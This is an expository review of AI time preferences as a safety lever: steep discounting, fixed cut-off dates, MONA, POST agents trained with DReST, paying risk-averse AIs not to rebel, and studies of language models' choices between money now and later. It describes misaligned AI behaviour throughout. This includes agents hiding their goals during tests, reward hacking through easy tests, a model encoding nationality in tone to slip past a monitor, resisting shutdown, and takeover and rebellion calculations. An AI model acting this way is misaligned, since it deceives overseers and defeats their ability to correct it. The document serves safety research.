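In 2024, Michael Cohen and colleagues proposed in *Science* that governments bar developers from building highly capable agents that plan over long periods. They argued that developers can't rely on safety tests of such agents, because an agent that cares about the distant future has a reason to behave well during a test and misbehave later. AI development has since moved toward such agents. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes AI training over longer horizons, and *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) describes agents that can use a computer to fill out forms and order groceries. Other proposals would let developers build capable agents but change the agents' objectives or training.

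### Steep discounting

One informal proposal from an online forum would make an agent too impatient to hide its goals during a test. Suppose an AI wants only paperclips, and during a test it gets a chance to steal materials for 10 extra ones. If it steals, its developers will notice and switch it off. If it behaves well, they will come to trust it, and a week later it will be able to turn the whole Earth into about 6 × 10²⁷ paperclips. A patient AI behaves well, so its developers don't learn its goal. An AI that discounts future paperclips by 35% an hour is supposed to take the 10 paperclips and so reveal its goal.

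But "35% an hour" can mean two things, and the AI gives itself away under only one of them.

| Meaning | Hourly discount factor | Present value of 6 × 10²⁷ paperclips in a week |
|---|---|---|
| Each hour removes 35% of the value | 0.65 | 0.0002 paperclips |
| Each hour divides the value by 1.35 | 0.74 | 760,000 paperclips |

The threshold is about 0.69. The size of the prize matters much less than how fast the AI could take over. At a factor of 0.65, a little over five hours of extra delay cancels out a tenfold increase in the prize, but the AI would hide its goals if it could take over in less than about six days. To catch an AI that could take over in an hour, its developers would have to make it so impatient that paperclips lost half their value every 40 seconds. They would need to know how fast the AI could act, and it might be able to judge that better than they could.

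The proposal also suggests a utility function that levels off as paperclips accumulate. If utility stopped rising at 10 paperclips, even a patient AI would gain nothing by waiting, and the exact discount rate would hardly matter.

Steep discounting also reduces the weight an agent gives to later harms. At a discount factor of 0.65 per hour, a harm two days away counts about a billionth as much as an immediate one. A constant discount factor may give the agent no reason to rewrite itself, but the agent would still have little reason to make the AIs it builds impatient, because it would care only about what they did in their first few hours.

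An impatient agent can also become powerful without planning to. If the quickest way to make paperclips is to build machines that also build more machines, the agent has no reason to avoid the power this brings, even though it wouldn't give up paperclips now to gain power later.

Such an agent would also be of little use, because it would value a report that takes eight hours to write at about 3% of its full worth. Supporters of the idea therefore see it as a way to test prototypes, and would make the AI more patient as they grew more confident in it. But good behaviour by an impatient prototype is weak evidence that a patient version would behave well, since the patient version has more to gain from deception. Misbehaviour by the prototype is more informative, provided that both versions have the same goals. The test also requires developers to give the AI the discount rate they intend,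 which they can't do just by setting γ in the training code.

### Fixed end dates

*Can time preferences make AI safe?* proposes cutting off an agent's concern for the future at a set date instead of reducing it gradually. It considers an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, whose utility is zero after that date. Deception takes time to prepare and benefits the oracle only later. If the benefit would come after the cut-off, the oracle has no reason to carry out the deception, and might even describe the plan to its developers if doing so gave it some utility now.

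A clear advantage of a cut-off over a discount is that no later reward, however large, affects the agent's choices. Designers still have to know how soon the oracle could benefit from deception. The oracle also needs a reliable clock, because if its utility depends on what the clock shows, it could gain more time by stopping the clock. The proposal suggests special hardware based on a process that nobody can alter, such as radioactive decay.

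An oracle near its end date has no reason to avoid an answer that would cause a disaster just after that date. If the date instead moves forward each day, so that the oracle always looks exactly one week ahead, then tomorrow it will take into account a day that it ignores today. This makes its preferences time inconsistent, so it may have an incentive to restrict its own future choices.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes a related proposal that Dalrymple made in 2022, to give an agent a time-bounded utility function so that it prefers to shut down after some period. This would remove the agent's reason to resist shutdown after the period ends, but not before.

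### Training one step at a time

MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) limits how far into the future rewards count in training, but still lets an overseer reward actions that help in the long run. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed it to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. They focus on hacks that take several steps, such as tampering with a sensor now to earn an undeserved reward later.

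Ordinary reinforcement learning can strengthen the first step of such a plan because it gives that step credit for the later rewards. MONA gives each action credit only for its own reward, which is equivalent to training with γ = 0. To encourage useful long-term behaviour, the overseer adds approval to that reward:

reward for a step = immediate reward + the overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer may consider the distant future when making this estimate, but the estimate must not depend on the action's actual results. An agent trained this way can learn a long plan if the overseer approves of each step. The patience in its behaviour then comes mainly from the overseer, because the training algorithm optimises over only one step.

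In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model read a programming task, wrote ten tests for a solution, and then wrote the code. It received one reward for valid, correct tests and another for code that passed them. Suppose thorough tests earn 0.9 and the code then earns 0.5, while very easy tests also earn 0.9 and the code then earns 1. Ordinary training uses the sum of the two rewards, so it favours easy tests, which lead to a total of 1.9 instead of 1.4. MONA trains the test-writing step on the reward for the tests alone, which is 0.9 in both cases, so it does not favour easy tests.

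The results matched this reasoning. With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests and scored well on them, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, it earned less reward during training but wrote better code, although both methods used the same rewards. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it. They believe this affected how it learned, so it is harder to know whether a normal model would behave the same way.

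In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan using only the rewritten text. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used the tone to decide on the application. When the researchers changed only the nationality on applications, the model's performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA performed about as well as a model can without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its performance.

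The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the model to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still encoded nationality in the tone. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

The remaining experiment used a simple grid in which an agent had to push a box into a hole. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each box and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the run when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both in. An agent that looks far enough ahead gains from doing this if the second box takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

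Here, Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. When the approval was accurate, an agent that optimised one step at a time pushed in a single box, while one with a long horizon blocked the camera. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. But even with large errors, some horizons were long enough for the task and too short for the hack. Designers could therefore choose such a horizon if they knew roughly how many steps a hack would take.

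The loan task showed that the rule against basing approval on outcomes is important. The researchers tried letting a frozen copy of the model finish the job and basing approval on its decision. The model being trained learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of the summary, and the hacking returned, which rules out this convenient way to automate approval.

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write code that checks for the expected inputs and returns the expected outputs. An agent also still has a reason to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately.

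MONA also gives up good plans that the overseer can't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They developed it for much more capable ones.

Myopic training also doesn't guarantee a myopic agent. Language models learn to write coherent paragraphs even though their initial training rewards them for predicting one word or part of a word at a time. A model that acquired long-term goals in some other way might still pursue them. MONA only ensures that the stage of training that uses it doesn't reward the model for setting up later hacks.

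### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley's POST-Agents Proposal lets an agent care about the distant future but removes its preferences about when it shuts down. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". The agent can prefer one ten-step trajectory to another, but it has no preference between a ten-step and an eleven-step trajectory, however good or bad either is.

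Thornley says an agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. If the fact-finding agent from earlier were redesigned as a POST agent, it would have no preference between finding 10 facts today before shutting down and finding 10 today and 10 tomorrow. It would prefer finding 10 today and 12 tomorrow to finding 10 on each day, but would still have no preference between either of these two-day plans and shutting down today.

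This violates completeness, because the agent doesn't find the plans equally good either. If the one-day plan and the original two-day plan were equally good, the one-day plan would have to be worse than the improved one. Without completeness, the argument of Thornley's Third Theorem no longer holds, so an agent can be patient without ever giving something up to influence its shutdown.

One worry is that such an agent would choose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown. Thornley replies that a competent agent is never certain how long it will run. Whatever it does, it assigns some probability to every possible run length, so its options are all gambles over the same lengths. Thornley illustrates this with an agent that wants paperclips.

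| | Shutdown after step 1 | Shutdown after step 2 | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 3 paperclips | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% chance, 0 paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. An agent with Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) compares the options separately for each run length. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip than resisting, whether the run is short (1 versus 0) or long (3 versus 2), so the POST agent allows shutdown.

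The proof also assumes that an agent with no preference between outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. For example, someone with no favourite flavour of ice cream won't bribe the seller to rig a wheel that picks the flavour. Thornley shows that under these conditions the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between lengths, and calls this property Neutrality.

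Neutrality alone doesn't determine whether the agent will invest. Suppose it can earn $1 for its user now, or earn nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. The first option is better if the run is short, and the second is better if it is long. Under some further conditions, which lead to a stronger property called Neutrality+, the agent adds up its expected utility for each length and ignores how likely each length is. Across the two lengths, the first option totals 1 + 1 = 2 and the second totals 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

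This rule introduces a time preference of its own. Suppose utility at each length is the sum of the rewards received, there are 100 possible lengths, and the agent weighs them equally. A reward at step 1 counts in all 100 totals, but a reward at step 51 counts in only 50, so it gets half the weight. Thornley describes how to set the relative weights of the lengths by training the agent to be indifferent between certain gambles. Suitable weights could reproduce a constant discount factor, so that the agent would discount as if it faced a fixed risk of shutdown that it could not affect.

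### Training and testing same-length preferences

To train such agents, Thornley and colleagues developed a reward scheme called DReST, short for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories". They first tested it in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, with simple agents that collected coins on a grid. An agent can press a button to delay its shutdown, which sometimes brings more valuable coins within reach. It repeats the same task many times but can't remember its earlier attempts. On attempt i, a coin of value c earns

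λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m

Here a is the number of earlier attempts in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. The number m is the largest total the agent could collect at the length it chose. Dividing by m removes the advantage of running longer. If the best short run collects 2 and the best long run collects 4, both score 1 before the multiplier.

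The multiplier penalises the agent for repeating a run length, not for choosing a longer one. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the short one in all ten attempts. On the next attempt, the multiplier is 0.59 for a short run and 1.69 for a long one. The agent has no memory of earlier attempts, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability, then collect as many coins as it can in that time.

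Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. Agents trained with DReST collected about three-quarters of the coin value available for the lengths they chose. This was 11% or 18% more than agents trained with an ordinary reward collected, depending on the learning algorithm. The ordinary agents did better on the training grids, so DReST may have helped by making agents rely less on memorised routes.

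A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports tests on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained the models on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts, each with a good and a bad option for a short run and for a long run. They then tested the models on new kinds of task, and on 500 prompts in which a model could make a longer run more likely by accepting a lower score for each possible length. Doing so always raised the expected score.

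| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing a long run | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Share of prompts where paying is the likeliest choice | 59% | 0.6% | 53% | 0% |

The last two rows are the most encouraging, because the training prompts never involved gambles. If DReST had just made the models choose more randomly, Llama's probability of paying would have risen towards 50%. But Qwen still has a 30% chance of paying, so if it faced ten such choices and each was independent, it would pay at least once about 97% of the time.

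Control prompts also showed that Llama had overgeneralized. It was reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so didn't lower its score, or improved it for every length. Qwen behaved more sensibly and was close to indifferent when influencing shutdown didn't affect its score. Both models only chose between written options, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent would behave over a long task with real ways to interfere.

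### Objections to same-length preferences

Thorstad argues that this kind of safety requires giving up a lot of value. Suppose pressing the button gives an agent three extra steps and lets it reach a second coin. An agent with same-length preferences presses it only half the time, even if the second coin is worth a million times as much as the first. This isn't a failure under DReST, which measures performance separately for each length.

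Thornley's answer about gambles means that a deployed agent need not choose at random, but the agent still won't give anything up to keep running, even when its user would want it to. If a delivery robot treated a flat battery as shutdown, for example, it would have no reason to detour to a charger. Designers might avoid this by defining shutdown more narrowly, so that the robot could go out of its way to recharge but still wouldn't give anything up to avoid being switched off.

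An agent may also resist shutdown if it takes survival as evidence of its own power. Suppose, in the earlier paperclip example, that an agent that resisted and was still running at step 2 would expect to make 10 paperclips then. Allowing shutdown gives 1 or 3 paperclips, depending on how long the agent runs, and resisting gives 0 or 10. Neutrality no longer determines the choice, and an agent that adds up the totals with equal weights prefers resisting, 10 to 4.

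Thornley replies that surviving after a weak attempt to resist would be even stronger evidence of power. In one example, the agent therefore prefers an attempt that raises its chance of continuing from 10% to only 10.01%. This reply depends on the agent seeing weak attempts as better evidence. Thornley also expects such cases to matter less as agents learn more about their own power over time.

Another concern is that an agent might create other agents that do resist shutdown. Thornley points out that the easiest way for an agent to make a new one is to copy itself, and that the copies would have the same preferences. A reply published with *Towards Shutdownable Agents* accepts that same-length preferences don't guarantee that an agent won't create agents that resist shutdown, but argues that the agent would not give anything up to hide what it was doing, so people could probably notice and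 intervene. An agent might still hide its work for another reason, for example if people would otherwise block a factory but leave the agent running.

These preferences also might not last. An agent with incomplete preferences can end up, after a series of trades, paying for something it could have had for free, and it might complete its preferences to avoid this. Thornley replies that the agent could instead make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but for safety it matters only whether developers can train an agent to do it.

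### Making AIs risk-averse instead

*Risk-Averse AIs* (William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley, Forethought, 2026) proposes making an AI risk-averse about its own resources, such as money and computing power, without changing its patience. It argues that people could then pay a misaligned AI not to rebel. An AI that gets nothing for cooperating has little to lose by rebelling, even if it will probably fail. A risk-neutral AI that sees a 50% chance of taking over the universe would accept only an offer of more than half the universe, even if it fully trusted the offer, while a risk-averse AI could accept much less.

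They recommend the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth, including the present value of its future payments, and α measures its risk aversion. This is the function behind the multiplier preferences of Hansen and Sargent, with θ = 1/α. It never rises above 1, so unlimited wealth is worth only slightly more than a moderate amount. Its attitude to a given gamble also stays the same as the AI grows richer.

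Suppose the AI thinks that a rebellion would succeed with probability p, and that people would keep their promise to pay with probability q. If failure and a broken promise both leave it with nothing, it cooperates when the payment exceeds

(1/α) × ln(q/(q − p))

With α = 0.01 per dollar, the smallest sufficient payments in whole dollars are as follows.

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance that people pay | Payment needed |
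|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | $82 |
| 50% | 51% | $394 |
| 90% | 95% | $295 |
| 99% | 95% | no payment is enough |

The effectiveness of steep discounting depends on how long a takeover would take, while the effectiveness of this method depends on how likely the takeover is to succeed. Because utility has a ceiling, rapid growth after a takeover can't outweigh the risk of failure, whereas it can for an agent that maximises a discounted sum.

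Time preference still affects the wage. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $394 is worth the same as about 10 cents a day paid indefinitely. A more patient AI would need less, because it would value future payments more. An AI with an hourly discount factor of 0.65 would need about $138 an hour for the same present value, so a small wage would not be enough if the AI were made very impatient.

Designers would also have to avoid making the AI too risk-averse. An AI with α = 0.01 prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 99% chance of stealing $10, but one with a much higher α would steal the $10. A lower α makes rebellion more expensive to prevent. At α = 0.000001, the payment in the second row rises to about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. Forethought argues that this could still be affordable for a highly capable AI, so developers would not have to set α exactly. But if copies of the AI cared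 only about their own income, developers might have to pay every running copy.

Critics doubt that training on small gambles would determine how a misaligned AI behaves when it could take over the world. Thornley has acknowledged that early experiments with small models gave good but far from perfect results at higher stakes. An AI might also become so cautious that it refuses to make deals as well as to rebel.

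Paying an AI for good behaviour may be less useful when people can't evaluate its work, as with much safety research. An AI that works only for payment has a reason to make its results look better than they are. Thornley suggests that people pay bonuses later, once they can judge the work properly. That could help, but an impatient AI would place little value on a bonus that arrives years later, and it would have to trust people to pay.

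Some critics would prefer a misaligned AI to take risks early. A failed takeover could be much more convincing evidence of danger than an AI's accepting money to reveal its goals. A cautious AI might also wait until it was strong enough to be nearly certain of success. Thornley replies that an AI would attempt an early takeover only if it had a real chance of succeeding, and that people could avoid this risk by making deals with it instead.

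No payment will deter an AI from rebelling once it is more confident of taking over than of being paid. Such an AI might even see rebellion as the cautious choice, because people could otherwise take away what it has. Forethought therefore proposes making deals with earlier, weaker AIs, paying them to reveal their goals and help align later ones.

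## What time preferences existing AI systems show

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning usually don't discount rewards. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the methods and found that nearly all training frameworks set the discount factor γ to 1. Yet many models discount money when researchers ask them to choose between a sum now and a larger sum later. Training without discounting need not prevent this, because γ applies to the steps of a training run, not to the dates in a prompt.

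### Discount factors and episodes in current training

In this kind of training, a step is usually one token (a word or part of a word) and an episode is one complete response. The model typically receives no reward until the response ends, when it might get 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With γ = 1, the value of a half-written response is then the probability that it will end in a correct answer. *TPPO* (2026), a method for training reasoning models, therefore credits each token with the change it makes to that probability. *VAPO* (2025) also uses γ = 1, as does Open-Reasoner-Zero, according to the survey *Reinforced MLLM* (2025).

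The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that not discounting makes sense because the episodes are short. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) adds that it avoids penalising long responses. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that a discount would shrink the reward at the end, which is often the only one. At γ = 0.99, the first token of a 1,000-token response would get credit for only about 0.004% of that reward.

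An undiscounted model has no reason to prefer a correct answer after 100 tokens to one after 10,000. Its training goal is like that of the robot that cares only whether its parcel arrives, but with a deadline. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) sets the deadline at 30,000 tokens of context and 60 tool calls. *KLong* (2026) trains agents on tasks that can take more than 12 hours. Because running every attempt to the end would be impractical, it cuts them off after a time limit that grows in stages. A long context window does not imply a long training horizon. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) can take in a million tokens, but its training rewards may not reach that far ahead.

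*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that OpenAI Five, a game-playing agent, beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in 2019. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives the agent's discount factor (γ) as about 0.99984. Each step took about 0.13 seconds, so the agent's effective horizon was about 14 minutes, while games averaged 40 minutes. At the start of an average game, the reward for winning counted for about 5% of its full value. By contrast, a language model trained with γ = 1 gives full weight to a reward at the end of its episode, however far away that is.

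Some developers use a discount to encourage agents to finish sooner. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes a search agent whose attempts at a task during training can exceed 50 rounds. Each step in a correct attempt earns the final reward multiplied by γ, a number below 1, once for every step that remained. If γ were 0.95, the first step would earn 63% of the reward in a 10-step search and 14% in a 40-step one. Moonshot applies the discount only to correct attempts. If failed attempts carried a penalty, discounting would shrink it for longer attempts and so encourage the agent to fail slowly.

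Training can also be short-sighted in how it assigns credit, even when γ is 1. Many methods use another number, λ, to set how far ahead they use actual results before relying on a learned estimate of the rest. *VAPO* adjusts λ to the length of the response, so that it uses actual results for about 500 tokens in a 10,000-token response and 50 in a 1,000-token one. Without this adjustment, its maths score fell from 60 to 45. But if the learned estimates are accurate, λ affects only the noise in training, not which behaviour training favours.

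These settings come mainly from open research, and other laboratories may train their newest models differently.

### Does a model take over its training horizon?

Training with a discount changes how long a model takes over a task. *GEM* (2025) trained a small Qwen model from Alibaba to guess a number between 1 and 50, with feedback on whether the number was higher or lower. With a smaller discount factor γ, the model took fewer turns and came closer to binary search, which halves the range each time and never needs more than six guesses.

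*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained four models of up to about 14 billion parameters with and without a discount. On average, the models trained with a discount were just as accurate but gave shorter responses. For the larger models, this also held on datasets they had not trained on. The theory behind the experiment predicts that too steep a discount would also shorten responses that needed the extra length.

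*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports the result that looks most like impatience. With a lower γ for the correctness reward, the model switched between approaches more often and quickly gave up on those that didn't seem to lead straight to an answer. Its performance also suffered when γ was too low. But the model may simply not have learned that persisting with an approach helps.

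*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) reports that search agents trained with a limit of 64,000 tokens improved within that limit but could become worse than before training at 128,000. The paper attributes the decline to a reward that checked only the final answer, which left room for shortcuts and made-up facts. A reward that also checked the evidence improved performance at both lengths, so a horizon inherited from the training limit can't by itself explain the decline.

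All these experiments concern how soon a model finishes its work. A model that has learned to answer in fewer tokens could still advise someone to save for retirement. Training episodes last hours at most, so a model that applied its training horizon to calendar time would place no value on receiving $1,000 next month. Models do choose delayed money, so their answers must come at least partly from another source, probably the human writing they were trained on.

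### Choices between money now and money later

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the delayed amount at which the model would be indifferent. If that amount was $2,000, for example, the model valued money at that delay half as much as money now. They then compared the resulting curve with constant and hyperbolic discounting.

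Mazeika and colleagues found that a hyperbolic discount curve closely matched the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o, while a constant discount rate matched them poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale and the constant-rate fit got worse. This trend describes only models whose answers produced a consistent curve, because the study excluded the rest.

They also conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but this doesn't follow from the shape of the discount curve. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.1 per month values money five years away at 14% of its face value, while an agent that discounts at a constant 1% per month values it at 55%. The hyperbolic discounter gives more weight than the other agent only to money more than about 30 years away, far beyond the delays in the experiment.

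In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a list of eight questions, each offering a choice between a sooner and a later payment. The later payment was always 20 cents in four weeks. The sooner payment came in one week and fell by one cent per question, from 20 cents to 13. Each model had to name the first question at which it would choose to wait.

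This table shows the very different discount rates that a few of the possible answers imply. The last column assumes that the same rate continues for a year.

| First question at which the model waits | Share of value kept over three weeks | Present value of $1,000 in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95–100% | $410–$1,000 |
| 4 | 85–90% | $60–$160 |
| 7 | 70–75% | $2–$7 |

The test therefore can't distinguish a perfectly patient model from one that discounts a payment a year away by more than half. At the other extreme, question 7 implies a rate that hardly anyone would want an assistant to apply to a pension. Because the sums are so small, the answers may also reflect whether a few cents are worth the bother.

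Mazyaki and colleagues also told the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented, and measured how far this moved the estimated discount factor. DeepSeek-Reasoner and xAI's Grok-3-mini came close to the largest possible change, which was 0.33. The other models did not, and some, including GPT-4o, moved in the wrong direction. Telling a model that it was a person in Iran, Europe or the United States made no clear difference. When asked the same question repeatedly, Grok-3 and Google's Gemma gave the same answer every time, while a small Llama model from Meta gave scattered answers.

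These differences show how well a model follows an instruction about time, which is useful in an assistant. They are weaker evidence about what a model prefers without such an instruction, because a model that can play both a patient and an impatient person need not have either attitude itself.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' choices form a sensible pattern. They offered Qwen, Llama and Olmo models a choice between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later, varying the amounts and the delays (up to 180 days). From the choices, they estimated how the probability of waiting depended on the extra delay and the premium, which is the percentage by which the later sum was larger. An agent that discounts should require a larger premium to wait longer.

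Most models did not show this pattern. For Qwen3-4B, the fitted surface implied that a longer delay required a smaller premium. Qwen3-8B showed the pattern most clearly, whether or not it reasoned in writing before answering, although reasoning changed the premiums it required. Reasoning made models follow the standard axioms for gambles more consistently but did not reliably correct their choices about time.

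No discount rate describes choices like Qwen3-4B's, so calculating one from them would be misleading. However, odd results don't always mean incoherent preferences. A perfectly patient model would choose the larger sum every time, so its choices would show no variation from which to estimate the effect of delay.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports discount rates from a standard 27-question test for people. The models' hyperbolic discount rates were below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people. At these rates, money due in 60 days would keep at least 77% of its value for the models and about 56% for people. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

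Their main model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, then failed a simpler test. It had to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, and was told when the decision had to produce results. If that deadline was one to five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. The model still chose the ten-year option in about half of the cases. Its choice depended mostly on which option was listed first, and the size of the larger sum made almost no difference. Of 30 models, only leading commercial ones, including Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, chose the feasible option at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed at longer horizons.

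A model can therefore have a low measured discount rate and still be bad at tracking when money arrives. Such an assistant could recommend a profitable investment that pays out after the user needs the money.

### Looking for time preference inside a model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tried to find which parts of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 produce its choices. They made it choose between a sooner and a later option, in many cases after stating a time horizon, and used a method called activation patching:

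1. Run the model on two similar prompts that lead to different choices, and record its activations, the numbers that its internal components pass on.
2. Run one of the prompts again, but replace the activations of one component with those from the other run.
3. Check whether the model's choice moves towards the one it made in the other run. If it does, that component helps to cause the choice.

The largest effect came from the attention component of layer 24, which moves information between tokens. Other methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, which include layer 24. In these layers, the model arranged time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries. Between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply, the model turned this information into a clear preference for the sooner or the later option. The same layers also held information about whether a chain of reasoning was reliable,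 so they are not dedicated to time preference.

The researchers then changed the model's choices without changing the prompt. They calculated a direction in its activations that separated short-term from long-term options, and added a multiple of it to the activations as the model ran. At layer 22, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, equivalent to raising its probability from 54% to 80%. Subtracting the direction made short-term answers more likely. In open-ended writing, the same method shifted the model between dealing with urgent problems and planning a strategy, but larger multiples made the text worse.

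The intervention worked best at layers 19 to 22. It worked only weakly at layer 26, even though a simple classifier could tell short-term from long-term prompts at that layer with 99% accuracy. So a developer who finds a readable signal about time in a model has not necessarily found what controls its decisions.

This is better causal evidence than a questionnaire can give, because the choice changed while the prompt stayed the same. But the added direction may make the model favour anything that sounds long-term, without changing how much money it would give up to avoid a delay. A stronger test would measure whether adding the direction moves the model's point of indifference by a consistent amount across different sums, delays and kinds of reward. The main experiments are also limited to one small model and one financial task.

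### What choices between sure sums leave open

Choices between sums of money are a poor measure of pure time preference, even in people. An agent that can earn 5% interest should take $1,000 now over $1,030 in a year, however patient it is. It may also prefer the earlier payment because it doubts that the later one will arrive. A model that imitates a sensible investor would make the same choices without caring less about later outcomes.

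Nor can sure sums distinguish a discounted sum from recursive preferences. A researcher who offered the neutral and cautious delivery robots only sure amounts would never discover that one dislikes risk. Questions like these could separate the possibilities:

| Choice | An agent that maximises an expected discounted sum | What another answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| One coin flip settles payments on two dates, or each date has its own flip | Is indifferent | An attitude to persistent risks |
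| Learn the result of a gamble early, with no way to use it | Pays nothing | A preference about when risks resolve |
| A prize on a sure date, or on a random date with the same average delay | Prefers the random date if it discounts at a constant rate | Risk aversion about timing |
| Two plans that differ only after today, with a good or a bad outcome today | Ranks the plans the same way in both cases | Preferences that depend on the past |

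None of the studies above reports a test of this kind. Tak and colleagues measure attitudes to both risk and delay, but in separate sets of questions. This is a serious gap, because Rios-Sialer and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models' attitudes to risk and time were entangled.

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) studies newer models, but only their attitudes to risk. Each model chose between a sure number of tokens in a game and an even chance of 20 tokens or none. GPT-4.1 was indifferent when the sure amount was about 7.6 tokens, and GPT-5.6 when it was about 9.5, which the study counts as risk-neutral. A model that was neutral towards every risk couldn't have preferences like the cautious robot's, but even-odds gambles over tokens can't show that a model is neutral towards rare disasters or losses that last for years.

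Tak and colleagues included choices between payments today and in two weeks, and between payments in two and four weeks. Their existing data could therefore be used to test stationarity, by comparing the two sets of choices. Their fitted surface uses only the gap between the payments, so it assumes stationarity. To test time consistency, a researcher would need to ask a model about a future choice, tell it that the date has arrived, and ask again.

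Models may also be imitating human text when they state their choices. The training data of large models includes many accounts of people who take money now over more money later, along with the standard questionnaires. When Mazyaki and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model to explain its answer, it replied that it had relied on "a model of common human decision-making" and had no use for money. Grok was the only system to justify its choices with an interest-rate calculation, while Gemini and Qwen models often declined to choose. These explanations may not describe what produced the answers, but we would expect imitation to produce human-like discounting. Tests with unfamiliar rewards, such as computing time for an unfinished task, might make imitation easier to detect.

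The wording of prompts also affects the results. Tak and colleagues told their models to weigh the payoff against the wait, which could encourage discounting. This problem may shrink as models improve. Mikaelson and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol's attitude to risk stayed the same when they reordered or reworded the options. Claude Opus 5 was less stable, and its point of indifference moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts were presented together or separately. Results about time from GPT-4o or a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model may not hold for current leading systems.

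### From stated patience to long tasks

None of these studies compares a model's stated patience with what the same model does as an agent in a long task. Rios-Sialer and colleagues list agents and longer conversations as future work, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers about lotteries may not predict how agents take risks.

Researchers could measure an agent's time preferences by giving it tasks in which effort now can save effort later. A coding agent, for example, could choose whether to spend 20 steps writing tests that would later save it 5, 30 or 100 steps, with the delay before the saving varying between tasks. Its choices would imply a discount rate per step, which researchers could compare directly with its answers to questions about money or about the same trade-off described in words.

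They would also have to distinguish patience from ability. An agent may skip the tests because it gives later steps little weight, or because it doesn't foresee that the tests will help. Telling it how many steps the tests would save, and checking that it can repeat the figure, would remove much of this ambiguity. The agent would also need a reason to save steps. A model trained with γ = 1 and rewarded only for a correct result may have none until it approaches its limit.

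## Whose patience an agent should serve

Even if developers could give an agent any time preference, they would still have to decide whose to use. A user may be impatient in ways they later regret, two users may disagree about how patient to be, and many of the people an agent affects may not be born yet.

### The case against pure time preference

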